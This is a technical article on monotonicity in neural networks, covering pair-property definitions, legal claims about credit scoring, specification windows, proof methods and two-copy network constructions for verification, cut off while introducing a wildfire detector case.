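# Monotone neural networks: specifying, checking and enforcing an order between pairs of inputs

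## What it means for a network to be monotone

A neural network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of house prices, where adding square footage to a house should not lower its predicted price. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because a network can fit its training examples well while its output dips somewhere between them. Anyone who needs the property must check the trained network for it, or build or train the network in a way that guarantees it.

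Monotonicity is harder to check than it looks from its definition, because it compares two inputs. Research on proving properties of neural networks has mostly studied robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input not change the prediction. Monotonicity must hold for every ordered pair of inputs in the domain, so there is no given input to start from.

### The order, the networks and a running example

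Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be an input with d features, each ranging over an interval, so that the input domain is a box. The coordinatewise order places x′ below x″, written x′ ≤ x″, when no feature of x′ exceeds the same feature of x″. A function f is monotone in all features if f(x′) ≤ f(x″) whenever x′ ≤ x″. Many pairs are unordered, such as (1, 3) and (2, 2), where each input is larger in one feature. Monotonicity does not restrict which input in such a pair has the larger output. Here and below, x′ is the lower input and x″ the higher.

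Few applications need monotonicity in every feature. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) splits the features into monotone and free ones. A network is partially monotone if f(x′) ≤ f(x″) for every pair of inputs in the box with x′ ≤ x″ on the monotone features and x′ = x″ on the free ones. If the output should fall as a feature grows, the same definition applies after replacing that feature by its negative.

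This definition lets several features rise at once. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines monotonicity for one feature at a time. The two definitions are equivalent on a box, because we can get from x′ to x″ by raising one feature at a time without leaving the box, and if no single step lowers the output, the whole sequence doesn't either. But Wurm allows any region that linear inequalities can describe, and on such regions the definitions can differ. On the diagonal x₁ = x₂, for example, no feature can rise alone, so every function satisfies the one-feature definition, while the joint definition still requires that f not decrease as x₁ and x₂ rise together.

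(Optimisation theory has a "monotone operator" too, but that is a different property: a map F from vectors to vectors for which the inner product of F(x) − F(y) with x − y is never negative.)

The networks here are mostly ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network, the activation function is either the identity or ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For a fixed choice of which neurons are on and off, the network is linear. f is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the box splits into finitely many regions with a linear formula on each.

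It follows that f is monotone in a feature exactly when its partial derivative in that feature is non-negative wherever it exists. This is the slope form of the property. The derivative may not exist at the boundaries between regions, but f is continuous, so non-negative slopes inside the regions are enough to make it monotone.

One small network will serve as a running example:

f_a(x) = ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

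The example network has one input, two hidden neurons and an adjustable weight a. Up to x = 1, the second neuron is off and f_a(x) = x, with slope 1. Beyond that point, f_a(x) = x − a(x − 1), with slope 1 − a, so the network is monotone exactly when a ≤ 1. For a = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The pair x′ = 1, x″ = 2 then violates monotonicity, because the outputs are 1 and 0 and the larger input has the smaller output. The size of the violation is v = f_a(x′) − f_a(x″), which is 1 here. For any a above 1, the same pair gives the largest violation, v = a − 1.

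### Why a counterexample needs two inputs

By comparison, one input with output 6 is enough to refute a plain safety rule such as "the output stays below 5". Albarghouthi gives a realistic example, for a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. A single situation that meets these conditions, but in which doing nothing scores 1,600, refutes the rule.

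A network's output at a single input can't show that the network isn't monotone. If the network outputs 6 at some x, for example, the constant function 6 is monotone and has the same output at x. The same argument works for any other input and output value. Showing that a network isn't monotone takes two ordered inputs where the smaller input has the larger output.

Whenever a set of recorded outputs shows that a network is not monotone, some pair in the set is enough to show it. Suppose we have recorded the outputs at a thousand inputs and found no pair in which the higher input has the lower output. We can then define a function that assigns to each x the largest output recorded at any input at or below x, or the smallest output in the whole record if there is no such input. This function is monotone and reproduces all thousand records, so the records are consistent with a monotone network.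 A negative slope at a single point also gives a counterexample pair, because the output at a slightly higher input is lower.

A requirement like this, which constrains the outputs at two inputs together, is a pair property. The verification literature also calls it a relational property, a 2-safety property or a hyperproperty. Another pair property is the fairness requirement, listed by Bollig, that any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, must get the same decision.

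Robustness around a given photograph also involves two images, but one is fixed in advance, so its output is known and only the other image remains to search over. Liu and colleagues define a similar property for monotonicity, in which one input is also fixed. They call f individually monotonic at x if no input that is lower than x on the monotone features, and equal to it on the rest, gets a higher output. Checking this requires a search over one unknown input, whereas checking the full property requires a search over two.

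### Uses, and whether the law requires one of them

Lending is the standard example. If two applicants differ only in that one has missed fewer payments, that applicant should not get the lower credit score. Liu and colleagues also mention admissions, hiring and criminal justice, and they give reasons other than fairness for using a monotone model: it is easier to interpret, and it may predict better on new data if the order holds in the real world.

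The required direction is reversed in machine maintenance, where a network estimates the remaining useful life of a bearing, in hours, from sensor readings. If measured wear increases and nothing else changes, the estimate should not increase, or the maintenance crew will leave the more worn part in service for longer. In malware detection, Albarghouthi describes an attacker who fools the classifier by adding code that leaves a malicious program's behaviour unchanged. A maliciousness score that never falls when a file gains content would prevent this particular attack.

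People often make the stronger claim that the law requires credit scores to be monotone. Wurm writes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but cites no law. For American lenders, the text to check is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the regulation's provisions on judging applicants, with official comments, in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*.

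Their one rule about the order of scores concerns age. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system but must never count being elderly against an applicant. Under the official comment, a system that awards points by age group must give applicants aged 62 or older at least as many points as the most favoured younger group.

The rule that people aged 62 or over must score at least as high as anyone under 62 is a pair property, but it is weaker than monotonicity in age because it constrains only pairs that straddle the age of 62. For example, a scorecard that awards 10 points to people in their twenties, 30 to people in their thirties, 20 to those from 40 to 61, and 30 from 62 on satisfies the rule, although the score drops at 40.

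A lender need not consider income. If it does, it may not discount income merely because it comes from, for example, part-time work or a pension, but no provision requires the score to rise with income. The provisions on credit history specify which accounts and explanations the lender must take into account, but not how a missed payment should change the score.

Supervisory guidance for banks does not require monotonicity either. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance and covers model development, validation and monitoring in general terms. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank for departing from it, though they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management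 Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators at the same time rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, so a monotonicity requirement cannot come from that bulletin either.

Wurm's claim therefore overstates what these American texts require. A lender may have good reasons to make its score rise with income or fall with missed payments, but Regulation B's evaluation rules do not require it to. Other laws govern insurance pricing and clinical tools, and for those the claim is unsupported but not refuted.

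### Testing, proof and what a checker can promise

Whoever wants the property still has to find out whether a given network has it. The obvious method is to try some pairs, and two small networks in Bollig's lecture notes show how far that gets. Both have two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first computes the larger of its two inputs exactly:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

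The second has the same shape, with weights that look more like the product of training:

0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

The network is not monotone, although the three outputs Bollig gives are close to the maximum and rise in the right order: 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). Where x₁ is positive and smaller than x₂, the third neuron is off and the first two are on, so the slope in x₁ is 0.24 × 0.33 − 0.84 × 0.1, or −0.0048. The output therefore falls from about 9.045 at (0, 9) to 9.026 at (4, 9). A tester could try many pairs before finding this one, and might then dismiss the small difference as rounding.

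Liu and colleagues found a less obvious failure in a network they trained on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk of reoffending. They wanted the output to be monotone in 4 of the dataset's 13 features, so they penalized violations during training. They took one person's record and plotted the output against each monotone feature in turn, and every plot looked monotone. But another input, lower on the monotone features and otherwise identical to that record, received a higher output.

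For example, let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both features between 0 and 1. Starting from (0, 0), raising either feature alone to 1 takes g from 0 to 1, but raising both to 1 takes it to −1. One-feature checks are enough only if they cover every setting of the other features, and plots through one record cover only one setting.

Random sampling can easily miss violations of monotonicity when there are many features. If a violation is confined to a region that spans a tenth of the range of each of 13 features, a uniformly random input lands there with probability 10⁻¹³.

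A proof covers every pair in the box at once, and a network with such a proof is called certified. A checking program is sound if it never accepts a network that violates the property, and complete if it never rejects one that satisfies it. A checker can trivially be sound by rejecting every network, or complete by accepting every network. A checker that samples pairs and rejects a network only when it finds a real counterexample is complete but not sound, so a network it accepts may still violate the property.

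(Albarghouthi applies the same two words to the translation of a network into logical formulas. A sound translation omits none of the network's behaviour and a complete one adds none. With the first, a proof about the formulas holds for the network; with the second, a counterexample to the formulas is a real one.)

For ReLU networks, a checker can always reach a correct answer. Bollig shows how to translate a network, together with a requirement on one or more inputs, into a formula of linear real arithmetic, whose truth an algorithm can always decide. But deciding monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, as Wurm proves while crediting earlier work with the result. A counterexample pair is quick to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

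Many practical checkers are therefore sound but incomplete. The simplest accepts a ReLU network only if none of its weights is negative. It is sound because ReLU and sums with non-negative weights both preserve the order. But it rejects Bollig's exact maximum network, which is monotone in both inputs even though it has negative weights in both layers. In the running example, it accepts f_a when a ≤ 0 but wrongly rejects it when 0 < a ≤ 1.

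## Writing monotonicity as bounds on input and output differences

Verification programs work with inequalities, and monotonicity becomes a set of inequalities once we look at differences. If x′ is the lower input, no difference x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ is positive. If the output does not fall, f(x′) − f(x″) is not positive either. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, a method for training networks to satisfy pair properties, use a template that covers monotonicity and several other properties. For all x′ and x″ in the input domain:

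if pᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ ≤ qᵢ for every feature i, then r ≤ f(x′) − f(x″) ≤ s.

The interval [pᵢ, qᵢ] is the input window for feature i, and [r, s] is the output window. A pair of inputs refutes the property if the difference in each feature lies in that feature's input window but the output difference lies outside the output window.

### Filling in the windows

If a feature ranges over [l, u], the difference x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ is smallest when x′ᵢ = l and x″ᵢ = u, which gives l − u. If the feature is monotone, x′ᵢ may not exceed x″ᵢ, so the difference is at most 0 and the input window is [l − u, 0]. If the feature is free, both inputs must have the same value for it, so the window is [0, 0]. Monotonicity only requires the output difference f(x′) − f(x″) to be at most 0, but the template also needs a lower bound, which is set using a large number M, the slack constant.

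Global robustness and individual fairness can be written in the same form. In the table, the selected features are the monotone features for monotonicity and the protected features, such as race, for fairness.

| Property | Input window, selected features | Input window, other features | Output window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | [l − u, 0] | [0, 0] | [−M, 0] |
| Global robustness | [−δ, δ] | [−δ, δ] | [−ε, ε] |
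| Individual fairness | [l − u, u − l] | [0, 0] | [−ε, ε] |

Global robustness requires the output to change by at most ε when no feature changes by more than δ. Francobaldi and colleagues impose it on networks that detect the digit zero in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.75, changing every pixel by up to 0.1 can shift the network's score by at most 0.75. The sign of the score decides the class, so no such change can flip the prediction for an image that scores above 0.75 or below −0.75.

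Individual fairness requires that two inputs that differ only in their protected features produce outputs that differ by at most ε. For a network that predicts crime rates, Francobaldi and colleagues make race the protected feature and try values of ε from 0.02 to 0.10. Francobaldi's 2026 doctoral thesis uses a looser definition in which the unprotected features may also differ by up to δ. Under this definition, robustness is the special case with no protected features.

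Swapping x′ and x″ reverses the sign of every difference. The windows for robustness and fairness are symmetric about zero, so a pair that violates either property still violates it after the swap, and a checker only needs to search pairs with f(x′) − f(x″) > ε. The windows for monotonicity are not symmetric, because it matters which input is the lower one. If the output should fall as a feature rises, that feature gets the input window [0, u − l]. For example, a machine's estimated remaining life should fall as wear increases. The output window stays the same, so one specification can include both features that should raise the output and features that should lower it.

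Some requirements can't be written as fixed bounds on input and output differences. Lipschitz continuity limits the change in output to a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs, so the permitted change differs from pair to pair and no single output window can express it. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) handles this case with output conditions that also refer to the inputs. Demographic parity compares the rates at which groups in a whole population receive a favourable decision, and no condition on individual pairs is equivalent to it.

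### Choosing the slack constant

The lower bound of the output window, −M ≤ f(x′) − f(x″), is equivalent to f(x″) − f(x′) ≤ M. It limits how far the output may rise from x′ to x″, which monotonicity does not do. The limit has no effect if M is at least the difference between the largest and smallest outputs on the box.

If M is smaller than that, the specification can reject a monotone network. For example, the running example f_a with a = 0 is f(x) = x on [0, 2]. If M = 1, the output difference must lie in [−1, 0], but the pair x′ = 0, x″ = 2 gives −2. A checker would report a violation even though the output never falls, and training the network to meet the specification would flatten it until it rose by no more than 1 in total.

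With a narrower input window, a small M limits how fast the output can rise. If the checker compares only inputs at most 0.5 apart and M is 0.25, the output can rise by at most 0.25 over any half unit, an average slope of at most 0.5. The network f(x) = x fails this test as well. In both cases the checker is still sound, because every network it accepts is monotone, but it is no longer complete, because it rejects some monotone networks.

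A safe M can come from rough bounds on the network's output. For f_a with a ≥ 0, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −a and 2, and M = 2 + a is large enough. If training changes a, the bound changes with it. (Integer programming has its own large constant M, the switching constant, which turns constraints on and off and has nothing to do with this limit.)

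### Mistakes in the input windows

A wrong input window can be worse than a wrong M, because it can make the property trivial. In the 2025 preprint of *SMiLE*, the table of windows gives the lower end for a monotone feature as lᵢ, the feature's smallest value, but the derivation above gives lᵢ − uᵢ. For a feature between 0 and 1, lᵢ is 0 and the window becomes [0, 0]. The specification then compares each input only with itself, so every network satisfies it.

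The conference version (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2026, *SMiLE*) has −M there. This is correct as long as M is at least uᵢ − lᵢ, because both inputs lie in the box, so their difference can't go below lᵢ − uᵢ.

A window can also be too wide. Boetius and Leue's formal definition of decreasing monotonicity in feature i covers all pairs in which the second input has at least as large a value of feature i, with no condition on the other features. Consider two inputs with the same value of feature i and different values elsewhere. Each is at least as large as the other in feature i, so neither output may exceed the other, and the two outputs must be equal. A network that satisfies the definition as written therefore ignores every feature except i. In a credit model with debt as feature i, income could not affect the score. The window [0, 0] on the other features prevents this by limiting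 the comparison to inputs that agree on those features.

### Why small steps are enough on a convex domain

The window [l − u, 0] covers every ordered pair, but a checker can use a much narrower one. If the domain is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs stays in the domain, the window [−η, 0] on the monotone features is enough for any η > 0.

To prove this, take any x′ and x″ with x′ ≤ x″ on the monotone features and x′ = x″ on the free ones. Choose a whole number k large enough that (x″ᵢ − x′ᵢ)/k is at most η for every monotone feature. Divide the line from x′ to x″ into k equal steps, with the points

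zⱼ = x′ + (j/k)(x″ − x′), for j = 0, 1, …, k.

All of these points lie in the domain because it is convex. From each point to the next, every monotone feature rises by between 0 and η and every free feature stays the same, so each consecutive pair falls within the narrow windows. The specification then gives f(z₀) ≤ f(z₁) ≤ … ≤ f(zₖ). Since z₀ = x′ and zₖ = x″, this means f(x′) ≤ f(x″). The proof doesn't require f to be continuous.

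The argument also shows that the preprint's table does limited harm. The monotonicity experiments in *SMiLE* used standardised data, which have mean zero, so the smallest value l is negative. The window [l, 0] therefore has positive width and is enough to ensure monotonicity, even though it is narrower than [l − u, 0].

In the running example with a = 2, the pair x′ = 1, x″ = 2 violates monotonicity by 1. With η = 0.1, these inputs are too far apart to count, but the checker can find x′ = 1, x″ = 1.1, where the output falls from 1 to 0.9. The checker finds the same faults with a smaller η, but the violations are smaller.

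The choice of η makes no difference to an exact check, but when the checker allows a tolerance, it changes how large a fall can go undetected. Suppose the output window is [−M, ε] rather than [−M, 0], so that each comparison may show a fall of up to ε. Over k steps, the falls can add up to kε. For example, with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the function f(x) = −0.1x on [0, 2] passes every comparison but falls by 0.2 over the 20 steps from 0 to 2. With the full input window [−2, 0], the same tolerance would limit the total fall to 0.01.

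The definition of robustness includes a tolerance, and the same accumulation limits how much a globally robust network's output can vary. In the MNIST example with δ = 0.1, any image can be turned into any other in ten steps that each change no pixel by more than 0.1. If each step can move the score by at most 0.75, no two images can have scores more than 7.5 apart. With ε = 0, the score could not vary at all. Boetius and Leue note that classifiers have a corresponding problem, because requiring the same class throughout every small neighbourhood forces the network to assign one class to every input.

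### Domains with gaps

The proof needs the intermediate points to be valid inputs. For example, suppose a machine runs at speeds x between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, and a network outputs x in the lower range and x − 3 in the upper. With η = 1, every comparison stays within one range, where the output rises. But the output falls from 1 at speed 1 to 0 at speed 3. The window η must be at least as wide as the gap between the ranges, which is 2 here.

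Whole-number features have gaps between all their values. For a count of missed payments, the window [−1, 0] is enough to establish monotonicity because it includes pairs of neighbouring counts, while [−0.5, 0] includes only pairs of equal counts. If a domain mixes whole-number and continuous features and allows every combination of their values, each feature can have its own η, as long as it is at least as large as that feature's widest gap. This works because we can get from x′ to x″ by raising one feature after another, and every intermediate combination is valid.

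The small-step test can miss a violation of monotonicity even when the domain is connected. Suppose the valid inputs form three line segments, from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then up to (2, 1), then back to (1, 1). Let f rise from 0 to 2 along the bottom, from 2 to 3 up the side, and from −1 at (1, 1) to 3 at (2, 1) along the top. For η below 1, no comparison pairs a point on the bottom with one on the top, and f passes every comparison. Yet (0, 0) lies below (1, 1) and has the larger output, 0 against −1. The chaining argument fails because it needs a path on which no monotone feature decreases, and any path of small steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) within the domain must go up the side and then back along the top, where x₁ decreases.

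### Checking one feature at a time

A checker can also solve a separate problem for each monotone feature j, with the window [lⱼ − uⱼ, 0] for j and [0, 0] for every other feature. As noted above, this is enough on a box, but on the line x₁ = x₂ it compares no two distinct inputs.

As with the box, one-feature checks are enough for any convex region that has volume, provided f is continuous. Any point strictly inside the region has a small box around it that also lies inside, where we can raise the features one at a time. Chaining such boxes along a straight line proves the order for any two inputs inside the region, and continuity extends it to the boundary.

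For example, suppose x₁ is a card balance and x₂ is the credit limit, which the balance can't exceed. The valid inputs form a triangle, and checks that raise one feature at a time are enough to cover it. If instead x₁ and x₂ record the same debt in dollars and in thousands of dollars, the valid inputs lie on a line, so a checker has to raise both features together.

### Monotonicity at a single data point

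We can also use the template to check one person's record rather than the whole domain, by fixing one of the two inputs at the record and searching for the other. To check individual monotonicity at x, Liu and colleagues set the higher input x″ to x and find the largest output among the lower inputs it can be paired with. If that maximum exceeds f(x), the input that attains it forms a counterexample pair with x.

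Francobaldi's thesis instead fixes the record as the lower input and searches among higher inputs. The two versions can disagree about the same record. In the running example with a = 2, every input below x = 1 has an output below 1, so searching downward from x = 1 finds no violation. Searching upward finds one, because the output falls to 0 at x = 2. For either version, a network is monotone exactly when it passes at every point of the domain. Passing at every record in a dataset doesn't prove monotonicity, because a violation may involve two inputs that are both missing from the data.

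In the COMPAS example, no one-feature plot through the record showed the violation. The earlier network g shows where it can hide:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both features between 0 and 1.

If the record is (0, 0), raising x₁ to 1 takes the output from 0 to 1, and then raising x₂ to 1 takes it from 1 to −1. The first step starts at the record, so it lies on one of the plots. None of the plots includes the second step, where the output falls.

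The same reasoning applies to COMPAS, where the record is the higher input. The counterexample input must differ from the record in at least two monotone features, because otherwise it would appear on one of the plots. If we raise those features one at a time until we reach the record, the last step lies on a plot and can't lower the output, so an earlier step must lower it. That earlier step gives a counterexample pair that differs in only one feature, and neither of its inputs is the record.

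### The slope form

As η shrinks towards zero, comparing nearby inputs turns into checking slopes. The slope form of monotonicity involves only one unknown input, and for a small network we can write the slopes down. Liu and colleagues do so for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where cᵢ is the output weight of neuron i, wᵢ its vector of input weights and bᵢ its constant. A neuron contributes to the slope only when it is on. The slope in feature ℓ is therefore the sum of cᵢwᵢℓ over the neurons that are on at x. If the smallest value of this sum, over all inputs in the box and all monotone features, is at least zero, the network is monotone.

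The formula shows why negative weights need not cause a violation. Bollig's exact maximum network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), has negative weights in both layers. Its slope in x₁ is 1 when x₁ > x₂ and 0 when x₁ < x₂. The last two neurons together always contribute 1 to the slope in x₂, even when x₂ is negative, because only the last neuron is then active and its two negative weights multiply to 1. The first neuron subtracts 1 when x₁ > x₂, so the slope in x₂ is also 0 or 1, and the network passes.

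The slope form leaves out the points where the slope does not exist, and this matters. Consider

1.5·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

This equals 0.5x + 1.5, so its slope is 0.5 everywhere. At x = 0, the inputs to the second and third neurons are both zero. The formula of Liu and colleagues counts a neuron as on when its input is zero or more, so it gives 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 there, a slope the network doesn't have on either side. A checker that takes the minimum of the formula over all x would reject this monotone network. The checker would still be sound, because the minimum also covers the true slope in every region.

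Tolerances on slopes accumulate as they do with small steps. If a checker accepts slopes down to −τ, the output can fall by up to τ times the increase in a feature. Checking slopes also misses a fall across a gap between input ranges. The machine network above has slope 1 in both of its speed ranges, yet its output falls across the gap between them.

### Other orders

Some monotonicity requirements need an order other than the coordinatewise one. Suppose a network predicts the risk of default from x₁, the number of missed payments in the past year, and x₂, the number in earlier years. A lender may want recent missed payments to count at least as much as old ones. An applicant with 1 recent and 2 old missed payments should then get at least as high a risk score as one with 0 recent and 3 old. The coordinatewise order does not rank these two applicants, because the first has more recent missed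 payments and the second has more old ones.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines monotonicity for any order of the form Ax′ ≤ Ax″, where A is a matrix whose rows each define a quantity to compare. In the lender example, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) give recent missed payments and total missed payments. The two applicants have the values (1, 3) and (0, 3) for these quantities, so the first now ranks higher. The template's input windows then apply to the entries of Ax′ − Ax″ instead of the feature differences.

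The slope form now requires a non-negative slope in every direction that lowers none of the quantities. For the lender, every such direction is a combination of two basic directions, adding an old missed payment and replacing an old missed payment with a recent one. The slope in x₂ must therefore be non-negative, and the slope in x₁ must be at least as large as the slope in x₂.

With the identity matrix as A, Wurm's definition gives the coordinatewise order. A row with −1 for one feature and 0 for the rest reverses the direction for that feature. To express a free feature, the matrix includes both the feature and its negative, so neither input can be lower on that feature and the two must agree.

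Leaving a row out of A can force different inputs to get the same output. For example, if A contains only the row (1, 1), two inputs with the same total are each at or below the other, so they must get the same output. The risk score would then depend only on the total number of missed payments.

Wurm also gives a version for classifiers: if the network assigns class i to an input, it must assign class i to every higher input. Checking either version for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so checking these general orders is in the same worst-case complexity class as checking the coordinatewise order.

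### Ordered levels and categories

For a feature with ordered levels, such as education coded from 0 to 4, the window [−1, 0] compares neighbouring levels. A checker might instead treat the feature as continuous, which is sound but also tests values that no record can have. For example, the network 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) outputs 0 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 1, so it is monotone if 0 and 1 are the only levels. Between them, the output rises to 1.2 at x = 0.6 and then falls, so a continuous check rejects the network.

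Many datasets use one-hot coding, which replaces a feature with one 0/1 indicator per category and sets exactly one to 1. With three education levels, the codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Moving up a level turns one indicator off and another on, so no two different codes are ordered coordinatewise. If we give each indicator the window for a monotone feature, the specification covers no pair of inputs with different education levels, and a network can satisfy it while giving the highest level the lowest score.

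A general order solves this. Let the rows of A be (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which record whether the level is at least the second and whether it is the third. A then maps the three codes to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are in the right order. For categories with no natural order, such as region, all the indicators are free and get the window [0, 0].

The fairness row needs similar care if race is one-hot coded. Switching from one group to another changes one indicator by −1 and another by 1, so the input windows must include both signs. The published table by Francobaldi and colleagues uses [−M, M], which includes both. The preprint uses [lᵢ, uᵢ], which is [0, 1] for an indicator and so excludes every switch between two valid codes. If race were coded as a single 0/1 indicator, the narrower window would do no harm, because the output window is symmetric and swapping the two inputs covers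 the other direction.

Francobaldi and colleagues' search problem restricts each indicator to 0 or 1 but does not require exactly one indicator per one-hot feature to equal 1. The solver may therefore return a pair of records that belong to two categories at once, or to none. A proof that no counterexample exists is still valid for real records, but the search can reject a network because of records that could never occur. Adding the constraint that each one-hot feature's indicators sum to 1 removes these cases.

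## Turning a question about two inputs into a question about one network

Most verification programs check whether a network's output stays within given bounds for every input in some region. To use them for monotonicity, we can build a larger network that takes both inputs and outputs the difference between the original network's results on them. Monotonicity is then a bound on the larger network's output. The idea comes from software verification, where researchers run a program alongside a copy of itself and compare the two runs, a technique called self-composition.

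### Two copies and a subtraction

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = c·ReLU(Wx + b) + e, where W is the matrix of input weights, c the vector of output weights, and b and e are constants. The two-copy network takes the joint input (x′, x″). Its hidden layer applies the same W and b to each half, giving ReLU(Wx′ + b) and ReLU(Wx″ + b), and no weight connects one half to the other. The last layer weights the first half by c and the second by −c, and adds them up:

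D(x′, x″) = c·ReLU(Wx′ + b) − c·ReLU(Wx″ + b) = f(x′) − f(x″).

The constant e cancels. For a deeper network, we duplicate every hidden layer in the same way and subtract at the end. The network f is monotone exactly when D ≤ 0 for every ordered pair.

For the running example f_a, the two-copy network has four hidden neurons:

D(x′, x″) = ReLU(x′) − a·ReLU(x′ − 1) − ReLU(x″) + a·ReLU(x″ − 1).

With a = 2, the pair (1, 2) gives 1 − 0 − 2 + 2 = 1, which is the violation found earlier.

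Both copies must receive the same value for each free feature, so the joint input needs that value only once. The COMPAS network has 13 features, 4 of them monotone, so its joint input has 17 values rather than 26.

D is 0 whenever x′ = x″, so its maximum over the ordered pairs is at least 0. The bound D ≤ 0 therefore leaves no margin even for a strictly increasing network, and a solver that rounds its numbers may fail to distinguish a maximum of 0 from a tiny positive one. A checker can instead search for pairs with D ≥ ε, for some small ε, but it then accepts networks whose output falls by less than ε.

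The construction doubles the number of neurons. A network with N neurons has up to 2^N on/off patterns, so two copies have up to 4^N. Analyzing the copies separately also loses information. For f(x) = x on [0, 2], each copy's output lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges shows only that D lies between −2 and 2, although D is never positive on ordered pairs. Exact checkers avoid this loss by encoding both copies and the order between their inputs in one integer program. Faster checkers avoid it by bounding how much each neuron's value differs between the copies.

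### Replacing the higher input with an increase

A verifier also needs a description of the allowed inputs. Many verifiers expect a box, but the ordered pairs don't form one. For a single feature between 0 and 2, they fill the triangle x′ ≤ x″ inside a square.

We can try to remove the order constraint by using x′ and an increase h as the inputs, with x″ = x′ + h. The order then only requires h ≥ 0 on the monotone features and h = 0 on the free ones. This change of variables is linear, so the first layer can absorb it, and the second copy starts from Wx′ + Wh + b.

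For a feature between l and u, x′ now ranges over [l, u] and h over [0, u − l]. Since x″ must also stay in the domain, x′ + h can't exceed u, so the allowed region is again a triangle. If the checker uses the whole box instead, it also tests values of x″ up to 2u − l. It is still sound, because the box includes every genuine pair, but it may reject a network whose output decreases only outside the domain. For example, f_a with a = 2 equals x on [0, 1], so it is monotone there. But the box includes x′ = 1 and h = 1, which gives x″ = 2, where the output has fallen to 0.

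One remedy is to cap the higher input at u, using one extra neuron per monotone feature:

x″ = u − ReLU(u − x′ − h) = min(x′ + h, u).

Another is to use small steps, since on a box it is enough to check each monotone feature separately for increases of at most η. If η is at most half the feature's range, two boxes cover all such pairs. In the first, x′ ranges over [l, u − η] and x″ = x′ + h. In the second, x″ ranges over [l + η, u] and x′ = x″ − h. In both, h ranges over [0, η], so neither input can leave the domain.

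### Small networks that generate and test the pairs

Boetius and Leue avoid the problem by letting the verifier search a box of unordered values and putting the order into the network. For each monotone feature, the verifier chooses any two values p and q in the feature's range. A small auxiliary network then sorts them. One neuron is enough to do this, because with k = ReLU(p − q),

x′ = p − k = min(p, q) and x″ = q + k = max(p, q).

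This generator produces only ordered pairs in the domain, and it can produce every such pair, for instance from p = x′ and q = x″. The verifier therefore checks all the required pairs and no others, though it checks most of them twice.

The generated inputs go to the two copies of f, and a second auxiliary network tests the outputs. Its result must be non-negative exactly when the outputs are acceptable, so for monotonicity it computes f(x″) − f(x′). In the running example with a = 2, choosing p = 2 and q = 1 gives k = 1, x′ = 1 and x″ = 2. The outputs are 1 and 0, so the test result is −1. If the verifier proves that the test result is non-negative over the whole box of choices, the network is monotone.

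The same method handles other properties of input pairs, because ReLU networks can compute maxima and minima exactly. The minimum of two test values is non-negative when both conditions hold, and the maximum is non-negative when at least one holds. For example, the requirement that D lie in [r, s] becomes min(D − r, s − D) ≥ 0. For Lipschitz continuity, the test network also receives the inputs. For a fairness rule about a sensitive feature with five categories, Boetius and Leue would use five copies of the network, one per category, and require all five to output the same class.

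The combined network's input branches into two copies, and some values may bypass the copies on their way to the test. The verifier must therefore accept general computational graphs, in which a value can feed several later operations, and not just simple chains of layers. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a verifier that accepts such graphs. This program bounds a network's outputs and, where the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The two authors ran no experiments, however, and expect that specialised methods will still be needed for speed.

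### A wildfire detector with one unknown number

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) used an auxiliary layer and α,β-CROWN to check a network in an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. The network receives two infrared crops of the same place, each 25 by 25 pixels. The earlier crop has no fire, and the current one may contain a fire. The network outputs a score, and the system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A brighter fire should not get a lower score.

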